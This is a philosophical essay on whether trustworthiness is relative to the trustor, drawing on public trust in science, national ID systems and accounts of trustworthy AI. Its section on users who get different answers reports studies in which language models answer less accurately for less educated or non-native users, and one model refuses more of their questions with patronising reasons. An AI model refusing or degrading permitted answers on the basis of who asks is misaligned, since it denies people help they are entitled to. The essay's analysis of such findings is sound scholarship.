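In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus set out when a member of the public is right to trust scientists about some claim. The claim must come from reliable research, and the scientists must believe it and report it honestly and in full. The trustor must treat their report as a strong but not conclusive reason to believe the claim, and must have good grounds for thinking that the research is reliable and the report honest. Irzik and Kurtulmus call trust that meets these conditions "basic".

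They require a report because we can learn from what people believe without trusting them. A dictator who fears poison may drink only after his aide has drunk from the same source. The aide's evident belief that the water is safe reassures the dictator, but he doesn't trust the aide.

The conditions on the scientists hardly refer to A. An honest report of good research is just as honest, and its claim just as likely to be true, whoever reads it. An absolutist could accept this, at least as far as trustors are concerned, because the scientists' trustworthiness so far depends only on the claim.

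Research seldom gives certainty, so scientists must decide how probable a danger has to be before they announce it. They may raise false alarms if they announce dangers too readily, or fail to warn of real dangers if they wait too long. Philosophers call the risk of such errors "inductive risk", and people can reasonably disagree about which error is worse.

Suppose scientists are investigating whether a town's old water pipes release a metal that mainly harms small children. Let A1 be pensioners who live alone and would have to pay for new pipes. For them, a false alarm would be 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Let A2 be parents who think the two errors would be equally bad.

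If the danger is real with probability p, a warning will be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and silence will be a miss with probability p. Write F for how bad a false alarm is and M for how bad a miss is. A warning then has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

For the pensioners, F / (F + M) is 19/20, so they want a warning only if the probability is above 95 per cent. For the parents, the ratio is 1/2, so they want a warning only if the probability is above 50 per cent.

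Suppose the evidence puts the probability at 80 per cent. For the pensioners, a warning has an expected loss of 0.2 × 19, or 3.8, and silence has an expected loss of 0.8. For the parents, the expected losses are 0.2 for a warning and 0.8 for silence. The pensioners therefore want the scientists to keep quiet for now, and the parents want a warning. With a compromise threshold of 75 per cent, the scientists would warn at 80 per cent, which is too early for the pensioners, and stay silent at 60 per cent, when the parents would already want a warning.

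Irzik and Kurtulmus call trust "enhanced" if, where public welfare is at stake, the scientists also give the possible errors the same weight as A does and A has reason to believe this. They compare two teaching assistants who supervise exams in separate rooms and each report a student for cheating. You trust both to be honest and competent, but you worry most about accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares this worry, while the other cares more about catching every cheat. You will be more willing to act on the first assistant's report. A colleague who worried most about missing cheats would learn more if the second assistant reported no one than if the first did.

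Irzik and Kurtulmus deny that scientists are untrustworthy to people just because those people weigh the errors differently. One reason is that the public may weigh them badly, for example by ignoring the harm to certain groups, and the public's mistake doesn't make scientists untrustworthy. This seems right about scientists' honesty and competence. But people also rely on scientists' announcements to decide what to do, and in this narrower matter, scientists who use the parents' threshold serve the pensioners worse.

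The scientists could avoid choosing a threshold by publishing the figure of 80 per cent and letting everyone decide for themselves. This would often be an improvement, but scientists also have to decide which data to discard and when they have ruled out enough sources of error. These decisions can make a false alarm or a miss more likely before there is any figure to publish. The town council also has to make a single decision for everyone about whether to replace the pipes.

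How much the disagreement matters also depends on the evidence. When the evidence puts the probability at 99 per cent, the pensioners and the parents both want a warning, and at 10 per cent neither group does. The same scientists, with the same threshold, can therefore serve both groups equally well on one question but not on another.

This affects what we should conclude from Irzik and Kurtulmus's main example, the British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a study of twelve patients that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. By the end of 2001, the relevant medical community had agreed that there was no evidence of a link. Investigators later found that Wakefield had manipulated the data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

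Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest that scientists had more reason than parents to fear a false alarm. Scientists had to consider the epidemics that would follow if many people refused the vaccine, while an individual parent could hope that other people's vaccinated children would keep the disease away. Irzik and Kurtulmus admit they have no data on how either group weighed the errors. They conclude that parents had good reason for basic trust in the scientists who denied the link, but could reasonably have withheld enhanced trust.

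That conclusion may give the difference in values too much weight. Studies from Britain, the United States and Finland had failed to support a link, so the probability of one was low. Unless parents wanted a warning even at that probability, they and the scientists would have wanted the same report in this case, despite generally weighing errors differently.

Irzik and Kurtulmus recommend forums such as citizens' juries, in which scientists and a representative group of citizens spend several days discussing an issue, including which errors they most want to avoid. A forum could lead the pensioners and the parents to agree on a threshold. If they still disagreed, the scientists would still have no threshold that suited both groups. Irzik and Kurtulmus accept that enhanced trust is hard to maintain when the public's views vary a lot.

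### Communities with different histories

From 1932 to 1972, doctors working for the US Public Health Service watched untreated syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and misled them about their treatment. Irzik and Kurtulmus think African Americans may therefore be justified in demanding more evidence of medical scientists' honesty than people who don't share this history.

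Trustworthiness need not be relative to the trustor, even when some trustors have more reason to be cautious than others. Suppose the doctors at a clinic today are honest and skilful with everyone. One new patient comes from a community that doctors have deceived, and another doesn't. The first patient has reason to ask more questions before trusting the clinic, but the clinic is equally trustworthy to both. The history affects only what evidence each patient needs. Similarly, the flat owner could rely less on a reference for Nora if it came from a known liar, but Nora would be no worse a tenant.

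In other cases the trustworthiness itself varies from one trustor to another. Suppose researchers test a drug only on men and recommend a dose that is right for most men and too high for most women. A doctor who passes on the recommendation is equally honest with all patients and means them all well, but only the men can safely rely on the advice.

In *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, Grasswick (2018) addresses both problems. She argues that marginalised communities can suffer an injustice when scientists produce powerful knowledge in isolation from them, and when society doesn't give them the conditions to responsibly trust the institutions involved. Isolation can make the research less reliable for a community, as in the drug trial. If the research is sound but people have no good way to find this out, they lose the benefit of an institution that is trustworthy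 to them.

Alfano and Huijts describe another way an institution can unintentionally serve people unequally. Officials have to know about people's needs to respond to them, and this knowledge often passes through several other people first, with a chance of error or bias at each step. A minister whose friends all own cars will hear about a broken traffic light sooner than about a cancelled bus. The minister may care equally about drivers and bus passengers but still respond less well to the passengers.

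Institutions also have to show distant people that they are reliable. Alfano and Huijts suggest that institutions explain how they reach decisions, and that people the public already trusts vouch for them, which means accepting responsibility if the institution fails. They think a trusted person's trust in an institution gives us some reason to trust it too, but not a conclusive one, just as Sarah's good experience with Jane was no guarantee for Bill. For a patient whose community has a bad history with doctors, the best person to vouch for a clinic may be someone from that community whom the clinic has treated.

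### A register that people can't leave

A national identification system lets a state register its residents and lets them prove who they are, for instance to open a bank account or collect a pension. Smart and colleagues wrote their defence of the absolutist view with such systems in mind. They worried that if trustworthiness is relative to trustors with competing interests, one system could hardly be trustworthy to a whole population. They suggest that the absolutist view would best serve the people who build these systems, but its usefulness to builders isn't evidence that it is true.

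Suppose an official asks the system for a list of Nora's past addresses and counts on getting it, while Nora counts on the system to keep them private. If the designers have promised privacy to citizens and obedience to officials, the system will have to fail either Nora or the official.

Smart and colleagues advise designers not to make both promises, but to publish policies that state what people can expect and to make sure that no policy requires the system to break another. Designers could also write the policies in a form that computers can read, so that the system could reject requests that violate them. A promise of privacy might also be conditional, covering law-abiding citizens but not somebody known to have carried out a terrorist attack.

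This can remove a real conflict. If the published rule requires a court order, an official who knows the rule won't count on getting Nora's addresses without one. Nora and the official will then expect the same thing, so the system can be trustworthy to both of them in this respect.

But a rule that let every official read every record would also give people accurate expectations, if the government published it. The advice helps designers keep their promises consistent but doesn't help them choose which promises to make, and Nora may care more about that choice. Conditions on a promise can also cause problems. The designers promised privacy to law-abiding citizens, and Nora is one, but she may lose hers if the police mistake her for a terrorist.

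People who dislike the rules usually can't choose another national register. Suppose a system recognises people by their fingerprints, and wrongly rejects one office worker in 1,000 but one bricklayer in 20, because handling bricks wears fingertips smooth. If the government publishes both figures, bricklayers know what to expect but may still be unable to collect a pension. As with the island's only doctor, an honest warning isn't much use to someone who has no alternative.

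The system is more trustworthy to office workers than to the other group because the same machine works better on office workers' fingers. This can happen even if the designers don't prefer office workers, and the domain, proving one's identity, is the same for both groups.

Smart and colleagues also propose giving people more control over their own information. Someone might, for example, let a bank see their date of birth but not their address. They compare this with a new phone, which may not do what its owner expects until the owner changes some settings. Trustors would therefore help make the system trustworthy. People who find the settings confusing will probably benefit less, so the system could become more trustworthy to some users than to others.

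### What an AI system is for

Governments and companies often describe trustworthy AI with a list of features. Simion and Kelp cite seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group: human oversight, safety and technical robustness, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fair treatment without discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability.

Simion and Kelp object that such lists don't explain why a feature belongs on them. A list might correctly sort familiar systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones but misclassify a new kind of system, because it doesn't specify what the features have in common. It is also unclear whether the features amount to more than reliability.

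The European list doesn't specify to whom a system must be trustworthy, although "non-discrimination" makes sense only if there are several people to compare. Under an official definition, a system could instead count as trustworthy if it does what the people who depend on it can reasonably expect in the setting where they use it. This would make the trustor and the domain explicit. Inspectors might still prefer the list, because they can check its seven requirements one by one, whereas under this definition they would first have to decide whose expectations were reasonable.

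Simion and Kelp look for a single explanation in a system's function. Their account ties trustworthiness to obligations, so they have to explain how an AI system could have them. It can't make a promise as a person can, but its functions set standards for how it should work, in the same sense that a heart should pump blood.

They distinguish two sources of functions. A design function comes from what the designer intended. An etiological function comes from something useful that things of this type have done in the past, which helps explain why the type still exists. A knife has the function of cutting for both reasons. If the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

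Simion and Kelp explain what is wrong with a badly designed cancer detector by appealing to the obligations it has as a member of its kind. Suppose a detector works exactly as its designer planned, but the design leaves it unable to recognise even the simplest tumours. Cancer detectors exist because they find tumours, so this one fails to meet an obligation it has as a cancer detector, and a detector that finds simple tumours is more trustworthy.

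The account also explains why some features matter only for some systems. Mortgage applicants need to know why a credit-scoring system rejected them so that they can improve their chances next time. Simion and Kelp think patients have less need to understand how a cancer detector works, because they could follow little of the explanation.

However, an agreed function leaves some important questions open. The function of finding tumours, for example, doesn't determine how likely a tumour must be before a detector raises an alarm. A frail patient for whom a biopsy would be dangerous may want an alarm only when a tumour is nearly certain, while a healthier patient may want one at the slightest suspicion. The pensioners and the parents have the same kind of disagreement, although here a hospital could set a different threshold for each patient.

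Carter objects that a system's function can be bad for its users. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. If it does this perfectly by promoting conspiracy theories, it seems to count as perfectly trustworthy on the obligation account. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only the function of representing the world accurately, which a cancer detector has. But then a system for writing useful computer programs couldn't count as trustworthy, however well it worked.

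In their replies, Kelp and Simion agree that the second option is unattractive and accept that other functions count too. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. They think moral norms may still require us to use the system cautiously, change it or stop using it, but that these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

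Rune Nyrup, another critic, would base an AI system's obligations on the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that this would spread moral norms too widely. They point out that machines have taken over human roles in factories, yet we don't think moral norms apply to the machines.

Kelp and Simion's answer about the recommender is consistent, but it sounds odd to viewers because they don't usually count on a website to keep them watching. The company does, and can plan its advertising on the assumption that people will stay. Because the trustors differ, the recommender may be entirely trustworthy to the company in keeping people watching, yet may fail viewers, who count on it to suggest things worth watching.

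The history behind a function raises the same issue. For a useful effect to explain why a type of system survives, somebody must benefit enough to keep it going. The people who benefit from knives are mostly those who cut with them. The people who benefit from a credit-scoring system may be lenders who want to avoid bad loans, not applicants who want an explanation. So to find out what a system's obligations are, we may have to ask whom it has served.

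Fei Song, a critic of Kelp and Simion, holds that today's AI has no goodwill and so can only be reliable. On Song's view, we can still trust the whole network it belongs to if the people in it have goodwill and the machines work reliably. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can do systematic injustice to certain groups even when everyone in it means well and every part works. If they are right, we can't tell whether a network is trustworthy to everybody who depends on it by inspecting its parts one by one.

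### Users who get different answers

The fingerprint machine does the same thing to everyone but works better for some people. A language model writes a new reply to each message, so it can also give different answers to people who need the same one. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the trustor by keeping the question fixed and changing only what they tell the model about the person asking.

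Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how accurately three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now well out of date) answered different users. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. Accuracy generally fell most for users who were both. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 they weren't statistically significant.

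Claude also declined to answer nearly 11 per cent of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. For the other two models, both rates were below 2 per cent. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found cases in which Claude's stated reason was that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

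The user's country mattered less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between countries, while Claude was significantly less accurate for Iranians.

The questions were identical, so these results are what we would expect if the models' trustworthiness were relative to the trustor. But few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The setup is less artificial for chatbots that store details about users from earlier conversations.

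*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on the same set of misconception questions varied by up to 3.8 per cent with the user's stated identity. The amount of correct information the researchers could detect in the model's internal activity stayed about the same, so the user's identity affected the model's answers but not the information it had.

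A model that treats users differently in this way is like a dentist who can keep everybody's secrets but keeps only some people's. Differences in ability don't explain the difference in treatment, although a model can behave this way without having a will or disliking any of its users. One proposal is to remove irrelevant personal details before the model works out the content of its answer, and to use the user's identity only to decide how to present that content.

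Sometimes the difference is only in tone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), researchers requested career advice on behalf of eight identity groups, with 30 prompts for each. The models never refused, and their replies were similar in length but varied in warmth and in how much they hedged. Whether this makes a model less trustworthy to someone depends on the domain. A cool reply matters little to a user who wants to know which qualifications a nurse needs, but it may matter more to one who relies on the model for encouragement.

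People who say nothing about themselves still reveal something by how they write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether wording alone affects how models respond. They took real requests people had written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into several English versions that kept roughly the same meaning but differed in fluency. They scored fluency from 1 to 4 on qualities such as organisation, vocabulary and grammar, then gave 5,000 of the versions to 34 openly available models.

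The models didn't copy many spelling or grammatical mistakes into their replies, but poorly organised requests with weak vocabulary tended to get replies with the same faults. Raising a request by one point on one of the qualities that mattered improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If each one-point increase has the same effect, going from the lowest score to the highest on one quality would add at most about 0.4 points. An AI judge rated the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human readers. Zhou and colleagues looked only at first replies, so a user might get a better one by asking again, though that would take extra time and effort.

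This result shows that a model's trustworthiness can vary with the wording of a request rather than with who sends it. If Nora wrote clumsy English, she would get the better reply by having a fluent friend rewrite her request, and the friend would get the worse one by sending Nora's original. This doesn't help someone who has no such friend. People often turn to these models because they find it hard to write well in English, and they are also the most likely to send requests that get weaker replies.

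Language matters too. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), models wrote consistently worse replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check that their AI judge wasn't simply biased in favour of English, the researchers translated English replies into Hindi. The judge still rated them higher than replies the models had first written in Hindi.

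In other tests, the language and the subject change together. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models were highly accurate about everyday culture in the United States, but less accurate about Ethiopian culture when the questions were in Amharic. The models may have had little information about Ethiopia. If so, the weakness would be in the domain, and an American who asked in English would also get poor answers. Or the models may have had the information but used it badly in Amharic. To find out, researchers would have to ask the Ethiopian questions in English and the American questions in Amharic.

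What users can do about a model's weakness depends on its cause. If the model is weaker in Swahili, a student in Nairobi who also speaks English can avoid the problem by asking in English. Someone who speaks only Swahili can't, so in practice the weakness affects every subject that person asks about. If the model instead has little information about a subject, such as a local custom, switching languages won't help.

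On the obligation account, whether such failures count against a model depends on what normal use is. Kelp and Simion require a system to fulfil its function only when it works normally in normal conditions. A car's navigation device doesn't breach any obligation by sitting uninstalled in a box. A company could try to excuse its chatbot's poor Swahili in the same way, by saying that the model's normal conditions are questions in fluent English. That would be a fair answer if the company offered the chatbot only to fluent English speakers. But if it advertises the chatbot in Nairobi as an assistant for everyone, questions in Swahili are normal conditions there.
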